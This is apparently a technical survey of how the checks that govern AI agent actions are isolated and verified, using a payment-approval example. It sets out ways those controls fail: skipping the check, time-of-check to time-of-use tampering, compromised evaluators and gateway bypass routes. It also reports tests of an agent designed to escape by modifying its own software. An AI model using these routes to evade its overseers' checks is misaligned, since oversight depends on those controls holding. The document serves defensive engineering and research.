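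The language-model judge cannot supply a useful certificate. It can quote the invoice sentence it relies on, and the core can confirm that the sentence is there, but no simple check shows that the verdict follows from it. The judge can also sign its verdict, but the signature only proves who issued it, and an attacker who controls the judge and its key can sign a false one. Signed records from people are more useful. If a payment needs a manager's approval, the core can check the manager's signature over the amount and the account.

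When a verdict has no certificate, the core can treat an allow only as the absence of an objection, and it must rely on deny-overrides and containment to protect the other verdicts.

### Mashin's governance operator

The company Mashin runs its workflow system for AI agents on the Erlang virtual machine (BEAM). *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) presents machine-checked proofs in Rocq about how that system governs actions. McCann works for Mashin, so these are the company's own results.

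Programs in Mashin do not act directly. They return *directives*, which are pieces of data that describe an intended action, such as an HTTP request to a bank, and an interpreter carries them out. McCann's governance operator, G, takes the code h that would perform a directive d and wraps it in checks:

G(h)(d) = run four checks; if they pass, run h(d) and then three closing steps; otherwise loop forever

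The checks cover the trust level, permissions, execution phase and any custom hooks. The final steps validate the result, record it and announce it. The endless loop represents a refusal because a program stuck in it never performs an action.

To state formally that governance works, McCann defines a predicate called `gov_safe`. It treats a program as a tree of events that branches on the possible answers to each event. It also has a flag, a, which is true when the program may perform input or output. The rules are:

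- A finished program is safe.
- A silent step is safe if the rest of the program is safe with the same flag.
- A governance check is safe if, for both possible answers, the rest is safe with a = true.
- An input or output operation is safe only if a is already true and, for every response, the rest is safe with a = true.

If `a` starts as false, a program that pays without any check fails the predicate, because no rule permits an operation while `a` is false. By the main theorem, running any program `t` through `G(h)` satisfies `gov_safe` for every `h`. The proof is 213 lines long and covers programs that never stop.

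The rule for checks sets the flag to true whatever the check returned. Consider a program that asks whether it may pay 40,000 euros, ignores the answer and pays:

check permission → receive answer b → pay → finish

After the check, the flag `a` is true whatever the answer `b`, so the program satisfies `gov_safe` even when the answer was no. Operations never reset the flag, so a program that checks once and then makes a thousand payments also satisfies the predicate. The closing step that announces a finished action also counts as a check under `gov_safe`.

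The theorem therefore shows that some governance event precedes every action. A refusal stops the payment because of the final branch in G's definition, "otherwise loop forever". If a programmer changed that branch to run h(d), G would let refused payments through, but the main theorem would still hold. McCann proves a separate theorem that is closer to what a company needs. It shows that, for a specification of the interpreter that covers trust levels and capabilities, a denied directive leads to no input or output.

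*Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (McCann, 2026) prints a stricter version of `gov_safe`, in which a failed check sets the flag to false and every operation resets it. This version would reject the program that ignores the answer. But the main theorem could not hold for every h under this version, because an h that performs two operations after one round of checks would fail at the second. McCann's account of the proof allows several operations per directive, so it matches the weaker definition, which is also the one given in Rocq code.

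The same paper contains the nearest equivalent of LCF's theorem type, a record called *GovernedHandler*. It holds some code h and a proof that running any program through G(h) satisfies `gov_safe`. Nobody can build the record without the proof. As printed, this requirement excludes no code, although McCann claims that it excludes code that acts without checks. The proof concerns G(h), where G has already added the checks, and McCann shows that every h has such a record.

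The headline total for the whole development is 454 theorems in 36 modules, with no gaps in the proofs. But McCann's own breakdown adds up to 548 theorems in 32 modules, the same figures Mashin gives for its public repository. Neither total is a good measure of the result's strength, since McCann counts only 30 of the theorems as core results.

### The proved functions inside the Erlang virtual machine

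Rocq can translate proved functions into ordinary program code, which is called *extraction*. Mashin's developers use it to produce OCaml functions that compare trust levels, work out which capability a directive needs, and decide whether to allow the directive. They compile these functions into a shared library and load it into BEAM as a *native implemented function* (NIF), which Erlang code can call like any other function. McCann notes that the C code connecting Erlang to OCaml is unverified. If the library is unavailable, the system uses a version in Elixir, a language for BEAM, which the developers test against the specification but have not proved correct.

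BEAM normally gives each lightweight process its own memory, so one can crash without harming the others. Native code lacks that protection. The official Erlang/OTP manual page *erl_nif* warns that a crash in a native function will crash the whole virtual machine. A faulty native function can also corrupt the machine's internal state, causing crashes or strange behaviour at any later point. One that runs much longer than a millisecond can disrupt the scheduling of everything else.

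This warning applies to the C bridge beside Mashin's proved functions. It applies more strongly to an invoice parser written in C and loaded the same way, because a crafted PDF could corrupt the memory in which the proved functions run.

To compare the runtime with its specification, McCann turned the specification into a 148-line reference interpreter and generated random directives, trust levels and capabilities. The tests check seven properties on 10,000 random inputs each, which gives the 70,000 test sequences in the paper's abstract. On the 188th input, the interpreter and the runtime gave different results. The specification allowed a program at the "tested" trust level to run a shell command, but the runtime blocked it. One part of the runtime required a capability named `compute.exec`, while the list of known capabilities contained only `compute.code.execute`.

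A mismatch between two names made the runtime refuse an action it should have allowed. The bug was therefore not a security hole, and it is a fair illustration of why denial is a good default. The developers added the missing name and found no further disagreements in later tests. All these tests compare decisions on directives, so they provide no evidence about hostile code in the same process.

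### How WebAssembly contains a plugin

A developer can keep the invoice parser in the kernel's process by compiling it from C to WebAssembly. An engine inside the process then translates the WebAssembly to machine code and runs it.

The module has a *linear memory*, a block of bytes numbered from zero. When the module reads or writes position i, the engine checks that i lies inside the block and stops the module if it doesn't. No value of i refers to the kernel's memory. An oversized supplier name that overruns its space still overwrites the parser's own data and may change the parser's verdict, but it cannot reach the other verdicts. It also cannot make the processor jump to instructions hidden in the PDF, because return addresses and machine code lie outside the linear memory.

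The module must also list its *imports*, the functions it needs from outside. McCann (2026) explains in *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* that the host supplies these functions when it starts the module, and the module cannot call any others from outside. A parser that imports no file or network functions therefore cannot read a credential file or contact an attacker's server.

Memory limits and imports do not prevent an endless loop, so some engines, such as Wasmtime, can meter execution. The host gives the module an allowance, often called fuel. The engine reduces the allowance as instructions run and stops the module when it runs out. The kernel can then record that the parser returned no result.

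McCann also has Mashin check a signed certificate before it loads a module. The certificate ties the exact binary to its list of imports, and Mashin rejects any module that imports a function outside a list of harmless ones. This adapts *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula introduced in 1997. A program's producer attaches a proof that the program is safe, and the consumer checks the proof before running it. In Mashin the proof is only the classified list of imports, so checking it is fast and took 39 to 42 microseconds in tests on four modules. McCann proved the theorems about this scheme by hand. The certificate limits what a parser can access but doesn't ensure that it reads invoices correctly.

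The adapter for the language-model judge is harder to contain because it needs network access. A developer could divide the adapter as Mashin divides its programs. One function would build the question, the host would send it to the model provider, and another would interpret the reply. The contained code would then never hold the provider's access key or open a connection.

All of this depends on the WebAssembly engine. An error in its compiler could let a module access memory outside its own, even if the decision kernel is small and thoroughly verified.

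### Governed MCP

Son's Governed MCP puts the checks in the kernel of Anima OS, an operating system written in Rust. It is a gateway for calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call tools. The agent is contained in a WebAssembly module and can reach tools only through the gateway. The checks all run in ring 0, the processor's most privileged ordinary mode, with no boundary between them and the code that combines their results.

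The gateway checks a call's format, the agent's trust tier and its call rate, then searches the arguments for known attack phrases. A language model then assesses whether the call is dangerous, and finally the gateway applies twelve fixed principles. To get the model's answer, the gateway compares its scores for two possible answers, which is faster than having it write a reply. If the model is unavailable, the gateway denies every call. If the model answers "dangerous", the gateway denies the call only when the confidence is above 90%. Between 70% and 90%, it logs a warning and allows the call.

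Son reports in the abstract an overhead of 11.3 microseconds per call. This figure covers the audit record and every check except the language model, which adds 332 to 556 milliseconds in Son's hosted tests.

Most of the protection comes from the model. Son wrote and labelled 101 test calls, of which 37 were dangerous. The full gateway blocked 30 of the dangerous calls and wrongly blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the model, it blocked only 10 dangerous calls. The model cannot supply a certificate, yet in this design it runs with full privileges.

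Son discloses several gaps. Among 59 routes from agents to the system, Son found six system calls that reach resources without passing through the gateway, including calls that fetch data and send messages. These calls belong to ordinary user programs, and Son found no such gap among the functions that WebAssembly agents can call. Son has withdrawn an earlier claim that the gateway covered every route. Anima OS also loads the language model without checking a signature, so anyone who can replace the file controls the model's verdict. The gateway does not yet examine tool outputs, which may contain an attacker's instructions. The agent's containment also depends on Cranelift, the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code, and researchers have previously found errors in Cranelift that allow escapes.

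Governed MCP also lacks a small verified core. The operating system's kernel has about 194,000 lines of Rust and no formal proof. One line of Rust often compiles to several machine instructions, so this kernel is probably larger than GCOS III, which Anderson judged too large to analyse completely. A flaw in the parts where Rust's memory checks don't apply could give an attacker control of the gateway.

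Mashin comes closer to the strongest version of the design because it has both extracted decision functions and certified WebAssembly modules. But its modules contain the programs that propose actions. To complete the design, Mashin would have to put each evaluator in its own module and keep native parsers out of the virtual machine.

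## The case for a separate process

An engineer who runs the invoice parser in its own process can leave it in C. The operating system and processor, which the kernel already has to trust, then keep the parser out of the kernel's memory. To contain the parser inside the kernel's runtime, the engineer would have to compile it to WebAssembly and also trust the engine that runs it. The advantage of a separate process is limited because the two processes still share much of the machine. The kernel also has to check that a verdict arriving as a message belongs to the payment it is about to make.

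### What the boundary gives and what stays shared

Programs refer to memory by *virtual addresses*, which the processor translates into physical locations using a table that the operating system keeps for each process. The parser's table has no entries for the decision kernel's memory, so the parser cannot address that memory. An attacker who runs code in the parser can change anything in the parser's process, but cannot reach the other four verdicts or the combining rule.

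Memory errors are common enough to make a separate process valuable. Before Chrome and Android moved to safer languages, memory safety errors accounted for about 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in Chrome and 76% of vulnerabilities in Android, according to Google figures cited in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026).

A process also has its own privileges. An administrator can run the parser under a user account that cannot open the bank credentials file. Separate accounts also help protect memory. Linux has system calls that let a debugger read and write another process's memory, and on some configurations a process can use them on any other process of the same user. If the kernel and its evaluators all run under one account, an attacker in the parser may still be able to change the stored verdicts.

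The kernel can kill an evaluator's process at any moment, and the operating system then reclaims its memory and closes its files. Killing a thread in the kernel's own process is much riskier, because the thread may hold a lock or be partway through changing shared data. The operating system can also cap each evaluator's memory, processor time and number of child processes. A cap on child processes would have contained the runaway malware in the LiteLLM attack.

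All the processes still call the same operating-system kernel, here called the *host kernel*. Linux has several hundred system calls, and a bug in one of them can give an attacker control of every process on the machine. Processes may also share files, which is how the LiteLLM payload ran in every program that used the same Python installation. A compromised evaluator with ordinary network access can send the invoice to an attacker or probe other machines in the company. Processes also share processor caches, and an attacker can sometimes infer another process's secrets by timing memory accesses. This doesn't change a verdict directly, but an attacker who learned a signing key this way could forge one.

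### Narrowing the shared part

Linux lets a process give up access before it handles hostile input. A *seccomp* filter restricts which system calls the process can make, *Landlock* restricts which files it can open, and a *network namespace* can leave it with no network connections. The invoice parser could load its libraries, then give up everything except reading its input, writing its answer, managing memory and exiting. An attacker who took over the parser after that could return a false verdict and use up its share of processor time, but could do little else without a bug in the host kernel.

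NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes a product that applies these mechanisms to agents, though not to evaluators. OpenShell moves the agent's process into its own network namespace, switches it to an unprivileged user, applies Landlock and then installs a seccomp filter. The user switch comes before Landlock because it requires files that Landlock restricts. The filter blocks the debugger calls, among many others.

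OpenShell's defaults are more lenient than this list suggests. If the host kernel doesn't support Landlock, OpenShell logs a severe warning and starts the agent without the file restrictions. An operator has to choose a stricter setting to prevent the agent from starting in that case. When OpenShell inspects individual web requests, its default is to log forbidden ones but still forward them. NVIDIA recommends using this logging mode to test rules, then switching to blocking once the rules are right. A trial period makes sense for an agent whose tasks vary, but a PDF parser can start with the strict settings because it needs the same few permissions every day.

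*AgentKernel* uses eBPF, a mechanism for loading small checked programs into the Linux kernel. Before a tool runs, a privileged program works out which files and network addresses the tool may use. It loads this list into the host kernel, watches the tool and every process the tool starts, and pauses any process that goes beyond the list. An engineer could restrict an evaluator in the same way. The system's developers argue for its security properties but have not yet verified them mechanically.

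All these restrictions depend on the host kernel enforcing them correctly. gVisor, a sandbox from Google, reduces that dependence by handling most of a program's system calls in an ordinary process, and that process makes far fewer kinds of calls to the host kernel. A small virtual machine goes further by giving the evaluator its own Linux kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out through the hypervisor or the virtual machine's simulated devices. Firecracker, Amazon's program for running such machines, simulates very few devices for this reason.

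Dobrin and Chmiel treat sandboxes as a complement to their authorization kernel, because the kernel decides which actions can happen and the sandbox limits the side effects of permitted actions. A sandbox around an evaluator limits everything the evaluator does except the verdict it returns.

The language-model judge's adapter still needs to reach the model provider. OpenShell gives agents a local address for their model requests and adds the provider's key outside the sandbox, so the agent never receives the key. The same arrangement would work for the adapter.

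### The External Verifier Contract

Evaluators that run in their own processes need an agreed way to receive requests and return verdicts. In *The Container Was Always There*, the developer suthakamal describes finding no such standard when he tried OpenShell with a personal agent that can read his health and financial records. OpenShell could limit the agent to two model providers but had no way to determine which of them should receive health data. His own classifier could do this, but it ran inside the agent's process, where an attacker could make it label private data as public. He proposes moving the classifier to an isolated container that OpenShell would call, and he thinks the main thing missing is a standard interface between the two. He had not built this when he wrote the post.

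Kondoju (2026), in *An External Verifier Contract for Agent Authorization Decisions*, proposes such an interface. It has a *host*, the program about to act on the agent's behalf, and a *verifier*, which corresponds to an evaluator. If the decision kernel is the host, one exchange goes as follows:

1. The kernel starts the verifier as a new process.
2. It writes one JSON object to the verifier's standard input and closes the input. The object contains a version number, the current time, a proof of the agent's authority in a format that only the verifier understands, and a description of the request.
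3. The verifier writes one JSON object to its standard output and exits. The object contains either allow, or deny with a reason and one of 15 fixed codes.
4. The kernel reads the verdict and enforces it.

The kernel sets a time limit (Kondoju recommends 10 seconds) and kills the verifier if it takes longer. The kernel refuses the action if the verifier's output is empty, is not valid JSON, contains two objects, has extra text around the object or includes a field the format does not define. It also refuses if the verifier writes a valid allow and then exits with an error. The verifier has to use the kernel's time to judge whether a credential has expired, so an error in the verifier's own clock cannot make it accept an expired credential.

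Standard output is fragile because a library inside the verifier may print a warning or a progress bar there and corrupt the JSON. Redirecting output in the verifier's own language doesn't always prevent this, since native libraries can write to the underlying channel directly. Kondoju's reference design therefore splits the verifier into a parent and a worker, which does the checking and sends its verdict to the parent through a private channel, file descriptor 3. The parent diverts anything the worker prints on standard output to the error log and writes only the verdict to the kernel. If the verifier cannot set up the private channel, it has to deny.

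The private channel protects the verdict from accidents, but not from an attacker. Malicious code in the worker can also write to descriptor 3, and a well-formed false allow passes every check in the contract. The kernel then depends on another evaluator to deny the payment.

Kondoju also publishes a test suite of 27 small verifiers, most of which break the contract in one particular way, such as hanging or adding text after the verdict. A maintainer of mcp-use, an agent framework, wrote a host from the contract's text alone, and Kondoju reports that it passed all 27 tests in an earlier version of the suite. The tests check how a host handles bad answers, but not whether a verifier's judgment is right or whether its process can reach the host's memory.

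The contract is an individual Internet-Draft. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, and submission does not imply endorsement. The current version expires on 28 February 2027. *Viswanadha Pratap Kondoju's Statement about IPR related to draft-kondoju-evc* (Kondoju, 2026), published on the IETF's site, discloses a pending patent application that may cover parts of the draft and states an intention to license any necessary claims free of charge. Kondoju founded Bolyra, which publishes a verifier for the contract.

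The standard request lists the agent, its project, program and model, and the capabilities the host intends to grant. It has no field for an amount or an account, which are the most important facts in the payment example. A company can add such fields, but its verifiers would have to be able to interpret them. Without them, a verifier can decide whether the accounts agent may make transfers, but not whether it should send 40,000 euros to this supplier.

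### The gap between check and use

Suppose the evaluators do receive the amount and the account, and the language-model judge takes two seconds to answer. In that time, hostile code in the agent runtime changes the account number in the request object. All five evaluators allow the original payment, and the kernel combines their verdicts correctly. The code that calls the bank then reads the changed object and pays an account that no evaluator checked.

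Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error. It can also happen with files. If the request contains only the invoice's location on disk, someone may replace the file between the parser's and the judge's reads, so that they read different invoices. A review verdict can lengthen the gap between check and use from seconds to hours, because the payment waits for a manager.

Passing one object from the evaluators to the bank code inside a shared runtime avoids the problem only if nothing else can change that object. With separate processes, the kernel has to copy the request into a message anyway. The remedy is to make that copy once and use it for everything that follows. The kernel computes

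B = the request as bytes, including the amount, the currency, the account and the invoice itself

h = H(B)

where H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. It produces a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same one. The kernel sends evaluator i the bytes B and a *nonce* nᵢ, a random number that it uses only once. The evaluator returns its verdict vᵢ in the form

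(vᵢ, h, i, nᵢ)

The kernel accepts the verdict only if h matches its own copy, the reply came from evaluator i, and nᵢ is a nonce it sent to that evaluator and has not yet received back. After combining the verdicts, it builds the bank transfer from B and does not read the agent's object again.

The hash prevents an allow for a 40-euro payment from being used to approve one for 40,000 euros. The evaluator's identity prevents the kernel from accepting the invoice parser's response as the sanctions lookup's. The nonce is necessary because if the agent submits an identical payment next month, the hash will be the same, and without a nonce the kernel might accept the earlier allow.

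A private pipe lets the kernel identify which process sent a reply. If replies pass through a shared queue or another program, each evaluator also has to sign its replies, because anyone who can write to the queue can copy a name, a hash and a nonce.

Kondoju's verdict format includes neither a request hash nor the evaluator's identity. It hardly needs them when the host starts a new process for each request, because the host knows which process it started and what it sent. But starting a process for every check is slow, so engineers will often want evaluators that stay running and handle many requests. Verdicts from those evaluators need to include both the request hash and the evaluator's identity.

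The contract's nonces belong to the agent's credentials, not to the evaluator's verdict. When an allow verdict comes with nonces, the host must record them permanently before it acts. If it acted first, someone could reuse the credential before the host recorded it. A payment system should likewise record an approval as used before it contacts the bank.

Binding protects only the fields it covers. Kondoju reports that an earlier version of the signature used inside Bolyra's proofs covered five fields but not the credential's expiry date. If a verifier didn't protect the date in some other way, someone could attach a later date to a valid credential and get an allow decision after the credential should have expired. The current version also signs the date.

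A matching hash also doesn't guarantee that two programs read the bytes the same way. If a JSON object contains the field "amount" twice, first as 40 and then as 40,000, some programs use the first value and others the last. The evaluators could then approve 40 euros while the bank code sends 40,000. The kernel can prevent this by building the message from its own typed values instead of forwarding the agent's text. Even then, a supplier may be added to the sanctions list just after the lookup, so verdicts should expire quickly.

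### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel, of ARYA Labs, built an authorization system that runs in a separate process from the agent. They argue that a control over an AI agent needs four properties:

- It runs in its own process, and the agent cannot write to its code, settings or stored data.
- It checks every consequential action beforehand and lies on the only path to that action.
- It refuses when something goes wrong with a request, and the agent cannot start or continue to act if the control is missing.
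- It records every allowed action in a signed log that outsiders can verify, using a key that the control itself does not hold.

The main program is written in Rust. Requests pass through four checkpoints before reaching it, any of which can refuse them: in the web server, in the application, at each tool call and in the client library. A Python sidecar process handles rules that change while the system is running, such as which software modules a worker may import. The main program communicates with the sidecar through a Unix socket, a channel between processes on the same machine.

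The sidecar is the part of the system most like an isolated evaluator. Before passing a rule change on to it, the Rust program checks who is making the change and limits the number, length and compiled size of the patterns. This caution is sensible because an empty set of patterns allows everything on the path it covers.

Dobrin and Chmiel attacked the system with 6,240 authorization requests and reported no successful bypass. They sent 100 requests to the decision function inside a single process, 102 to a copy in a clean virtual machine and 6,038 to the compiled kernel over HTTP. The attacks included forged approvals, replayed approvals and attempts to get around the kill switch. In a separate test, an agent designed to escape tried to modify its own software 1,000 times. The kernel refused all 704 attempts on safety-critical parts and allowed 296 harmless changes. With the kill switch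 on, it refused another 300 changes, including 91 harmless ones.

The developers are fairly open about the limits of their tests. They found no bypasses, but they tried thousands of variations on a short list of attack types, and those results reveal little about other types. They assumed that the attacker could not read the operator's signing key or change the sidecar's environment. They did not confirm that the changes the kernel allowed persisted, and no outside team has attacked a live deployment. They ran the tests inside a larger system of their own, so the public code is not enough to repeat the tests.

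All these attacks came from the agent's side, so the results support separating the agent from the authorization system, which few people in this dispute would question. Dobrin and Chmiel report no test in which an attacker took over the Python sidecar and then tried to reach the Rust program's memory or send it false answers. The results are therefore almost no evidence for or against separating evaluators from a decision kernel.

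After moving the kernel from Python to Rust, the team began replaying its whole set of test requests every day against the running Rust program and its sidecar. The first run found nine disagreements that smaller, sampled tests had missed, including differences in decisions and in the handling of malformed requests. The team attributed some to faults in the Rust code and others to outdated expectations in the tests. The process boundary didn't cause these faults, but a team that splits its checks across processes should test the real connection between them.

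The abstract also claims a machine-checked proof that the production decision function fails closed. The developers used Kani, a tool that checks Rust code for every possible input within set bounds. The function they checked belongs to a *circuit breaker* in the client library, which stops sending requests to the kernel after repeated failures. It has three inputs: whether the breaker is closed (requests flow normally), open (requests stop) or half-open (one trial request may go through); whether a waiting period has passed; and whether a trial request is already under way. That gives

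3 × 2 × 2 = 12

possible cases. The function has to refuse in four of them, two where the breaker is open and the wait has not ended, and two where it is half-open and a trial is under way. An ordinary test that runs through all twelve cases, which the developers also provide, establishes the same thing.

When this function permits a call, the client may contact the kernel, which can still refuse the action. The function never receives an amount, an account or a policy, so the proof would remain valid even if the policy allowed every payment. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that they have tested policy evaluation and approval signing but have not proved them correct.

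### Who holds the credentials

Critics of outside checkers object that an agent can fail to call them. Dobrin and Chmiel themselves raise this objection against the Microsoft Authorization Fabric, a design from a Microsoft community blog. Its decision service runs outside the agent's process, but the agent's runtime has to call it and obey its answer. The objection applies equally to the in-process libraries that Son criticises.

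An agent can skip the check and send a transfer itself if its runtime has the bank's access key and a network connection, however well the company has isolated its evaluators. Giving the key only to the enforcement point prevents this.

OpenShell follows this principle. According to NVIDIA, a supervisor keeps the real service credentials outside the agent's workload and inserts them into a request only after the request has passed its checks. The agent's network namespace has no route except through OpenShell's proxy, so the agent can't bypass the proxy by ignoring its proxy settings. An operator can still weaken part of this protection by adding a model provider's address directly to the list of permitted destinations. NVIDIA warns against this because the agent could then use a stolen key there.

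*AgentKernel* sets the same condition. The agent must not keep credentials, tool connections or storage access that bypass AgentKernel's interfaces, and whoever deploys the system must ensure this. If the condition holds, *AgentKernel* treats the choice between an embedded library, a gateway and a sidecar as secondary. Dobrin and Chmiel disagree because they consider any control in the agent's address space to be within the agent's reach.

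Dobrin and Chmiel's argument for a separate process holds for agents that can run code, because a library in the agent's process has to keep its credentials in that process's memory, where the agent's code can find them. The argument is weaker for a model that only produces text, which a fixed program then turns into tool calls. The model cannot read that program's memory unless an attacker finds a bug in the program or one of its tools exposes the memory.

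Separate processes can also keep credentials away from the evaluators. None of the five payment evaluators needs the bank's key, so the key can stay with the enforcement point while each evaluator receives only the data it has to check. AgentKernel's input checks include a language-model classifier, and its local trusted service holds the agent's private signing key and hosts the pluggable security modules. If those modules run in the same process as the key, an attacker who can run code in one of them can sign as the agent, even though the agent never had access to the key.

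## The case for an enclave or confidential virtual machine

Process isolation does not stop a machine's administrator from reading an evaluator's memory or replacing its program. A company may accept this risk on its own server, where it employs the administrator, but it may not on a rented one. A bank that wants evidence of a sanctions check before each transfer may not accept it on either server.

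Signed logs don't give the bank that evidence, because the software that signs an agent's action log is the same software whose integrity is in doubt (Sokolov, 2026, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*). After someone swaps the model or switches off a safety filter, the runtime still holds its signing key and can write well-formed records.

A processor can provide better evidence if it holds a key that the operator cannot extract and uses that key to sign a record of which code it loaded. It can also stop the operator from reading an evaluator's memory, which keeps keys and customer data private on a machine the evaluator's users don't trust.

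### Memory encryption, measurement and attestation

The processor encrypts protected data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. Encryption alone would not stop the host from overwriting that data, so the processor also controls which software can access each page of memory.

Intel SGX protects an enclave inside an ordinary process, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains that SEV-SNP uses a table to record who owns each page of physical memory, and that a separate security processor on the chip sets up the table.

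A PDF parser written for Linux can run unchanged in a confidential virtual machine, but the Linux kernel inside that machine then becomes part of the parser's trusted computing base. An enclave can exclude the operating system from that base, though developers usually have to adapt the program because an enclave cannot make system calls and relies on its host process to make them.

As the processor loads an enclave, it computes a hash, called the *measurement*, of the contents. Changing one line of the code changes the hash. For a virtual machine, the measurement covers its initial state, which may include the Linux kernel and its settings. The measurement doesn't cover files that the program reads later. The sanctions list changes too often to be part of the measured code, so the lookup has to check the publisher's signature on the list and report which version it used.

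To obtain an attestation, the evaluator asks the processor for a signed document that contains the measurement and a short piece of data from the evaluator. The manufacturer certifies the signing key. Sokolov describes three roles from the IETF's remote attestation architecture. An *attester* produces the evidence, a *verifier* compares it with the expected measurements and the manufacturer's certificates, and a *relying party* acts on the result. The decision kernel can be both verifier and relying party for its evaluators, but the operator under suspicion must not control the verifier.

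### From measured code to a signed verdict

Suppose the sanctions lookup runs in an enclave. Someone has reviewed its source code, built the program and recorded its expected measurement, m*. A verdict could then reach the decision kernel as follows:

1. The processor loads the lookup and computes its measurement, m.
2. The lookup generates a private key s, which never leaves the enclave, and a matching public key p.
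3. The kernel sends a random challenge c. The lookup asks the processor to attest the hash d = H(p, c).
4. The kernel checks the manufacturer's certificates, that m = m*, and that d matches p and c. It also checks that the processor's firmware is up to date and that debugging is off. The kernel now knows that p belongs to the reviewed program.
5. For each payment, the kernel sends the request bytes B and a nonce n. The lookup returns its verdict, H(B), its own name, n and the version of the sanctions list, all signed with s.
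6. The kernel checks the signature with p, compares the hash and the nonce with its own copies, and combines the verdict with the others.

The challenge prevents the operator from replaying an old attestation. If the operator replaces the lookup with a program that always returns allow, the new program has a different measurement and no access to s.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler version, built for people who use someone else's agent and want to know whether its advertised safety check ran. The enclave contains an open-source guardrail and a wrapper program that handles all the agent's inputs and outputs. The developer loads the private agent afterwards. For each response r to an input x, the wrapper requests a new attestation containing H(x, r), which the user can check offline. Creating each attestation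 took about 98 milliseconds. The permanent key in the steps above avoids this delay for every verdict after the first.

In 210 tests, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the attestation or the response itself, and the checks caught every change. Hashes and signatures should always detect such changes, so the tests mainly show that the team connected the parts correctly. The prototype uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and relies on Amazon's hypervisor to measure the code and protect the keys. The design therefore protects users from the agent's developer, but not from the cloud provider.

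Protecting the evaluator achieves little if the operator controls the decision kernel, because an administrator who can rewrite the kernel can make it ignore the lookup's verdict. The kernel therefore has to run in protected memory too, or on a machine that the operator doesn't control. Alternatively, the bank can check the signed verdicts itself and refuse any transfer that lacks them. This would close a gap in the authenticated-workflows system, where an ordinary bank can't tell that the company's sanctions lookup returned deny.

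Sokolov applies the same idea to records that an auditor reads later. The design uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records hashes of the software a machine loads at startup but doesn't encrypt the machine's memory. The TPM signs those hashes together with a hash of the action's outcome and a fresh nonce. An auditor can then detect when an action that looks properly authorised in the log came from a machine running a different model from the one the operator declared.

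In Sokolov's test, the verifier accepted a good record and rejected three others: one with a changed model measurement, one with a replayed attestation and one with a forged outcome. The TPM was a software emulator, the record was synthetic, and an arbitrary value stood in for the model's hash. The test shows that the record format can work, which is all Sokolov claims.

### A suspect evaluator still needs a sandbox

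SGX's designers assumed that the enclave was trustworthy and everything around it was suspect. *SGXJail* (Weiser, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) explains that, as a result, the host process can't look inside the enclave, but the enclave, which occupies part of the host's address space, can read and write all of the host's memory. The enclave can also choose where in the host's code execution resumes when it hands control back. *Practical Enclave Malware with Intel SGX* (2019) showed that a hostile enclave could use this access to take over a host program that wasn't cooperating with it.

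Suppose an engineer puts the invoice parser in an enclave inside the decision kernel's process. A crafted PDF that takes over the parser gives the attacker access to the kernel's memory, including the other four verdicts. The kernel is as exposed as it would be in a shared runtime with no containment, and possibly more, because security software cannot inspect the enclave for malicious code.

SGXJail moves the enclave into a separate sandbox process. The two processes exchange requests and replies through a small block of shared memory. The program copies each reply before using it, so the enclave cannot change it afterwards. The sandbox process can make only two system calls, one to wait for or signal the other process and one to exit. A hostile enclave can still take over the sandbox process, but it gains very little. Existing enclaves work without changes, and on the test laptop each call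 took about 3 microseconds longer.

*Towards Efficiently Establishing Mutual Distrust Between Host Application and Enclave for SGX* (2020) presents an alternative called SGXCapsule, which confines the enclave without moving it out of the host process. An enclave protects an evaluator from the host, but the engineer still has to protect the decision kernel from the evaluator, either by confining the enclave within the host process or by moving it to a separate one.

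A confidential virtual machine has its own address space, and the hypervisor still limits what it can reach, so it doesn't have SGX's one-sided access. But an attacker who takes over a parser inside one can use the machine's credentials and network connections. If several evaluators share the machine, only its Linux kernel separates them.

### False replies from the operating system

An enclave depends on the untrusted operating system for files, network data and more memory. The operating system can return false results that cause correct code to compromise itself. Stephen Checkoway and Hovav Shacham named these *Iago attacks* in 2013.

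For example, a program may request a fresh block of memory and receive the address of memory it is already using. If it uses the address without checking it, it overwrites its own data. Similarly, the sanctions lookup could request the current date and receive last month's date and sanctions list. The publisher's signature on the old list is genuine, so the lookup would clear a supplier that the publisher has since added. The lookup's measurement and its signature on the verdict would still be correct.

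Engineers can defend against this by treating every reply as hostile input. The lookup can reject memory addresses that overlap its own data. It can take the date and the minimum list version from the decision kernel's request, if the kernel is also protected and has a reliable source for both.

A confidential virtual machine needs fewer such checks because its own Linux kernel handles most system calls. The host still supplies the disk and network and decides when the machine runs, so even with attestation, the host can always prevent an evaluator from responding.

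Weiser and colleagues say that SGXJail doesn't address Iago attacks. Attacks can also go in the other direction, with a hostile enclave sending malformed replies to its host program, so the decision kernel must check the form of every verdict, even one with a valid signature.

### Airlock

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, applies confidential virtual machines directly to agent governance. It is designed to keep enforcing its policies even after an agent has taken over its own operating system, including with the host's help. Airlock uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which is comparable to TDX and SEV-SNP.

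Airlock uses two confidential virtual machines. The *workload* machine contains the agent, its tools and its subagents, along with two small helper programs from the governance system. Airlock treats these helpers as untrusted because the agent might take them over. The *Airlock* machine contains OpenShell's supervisor, the policy engines, the credentials and the audit ledger.

The agent's machine has no usable disk or network connection of its own. Every file access and network connection goes through the Airlock machine, which checks it against the user's policy. As in OpenShell, the agent never holds the real credentials. Trusted firmware ensures that the agent's machine can share memory only with the Airlock machine, so the host cannot read or change what passes between them.

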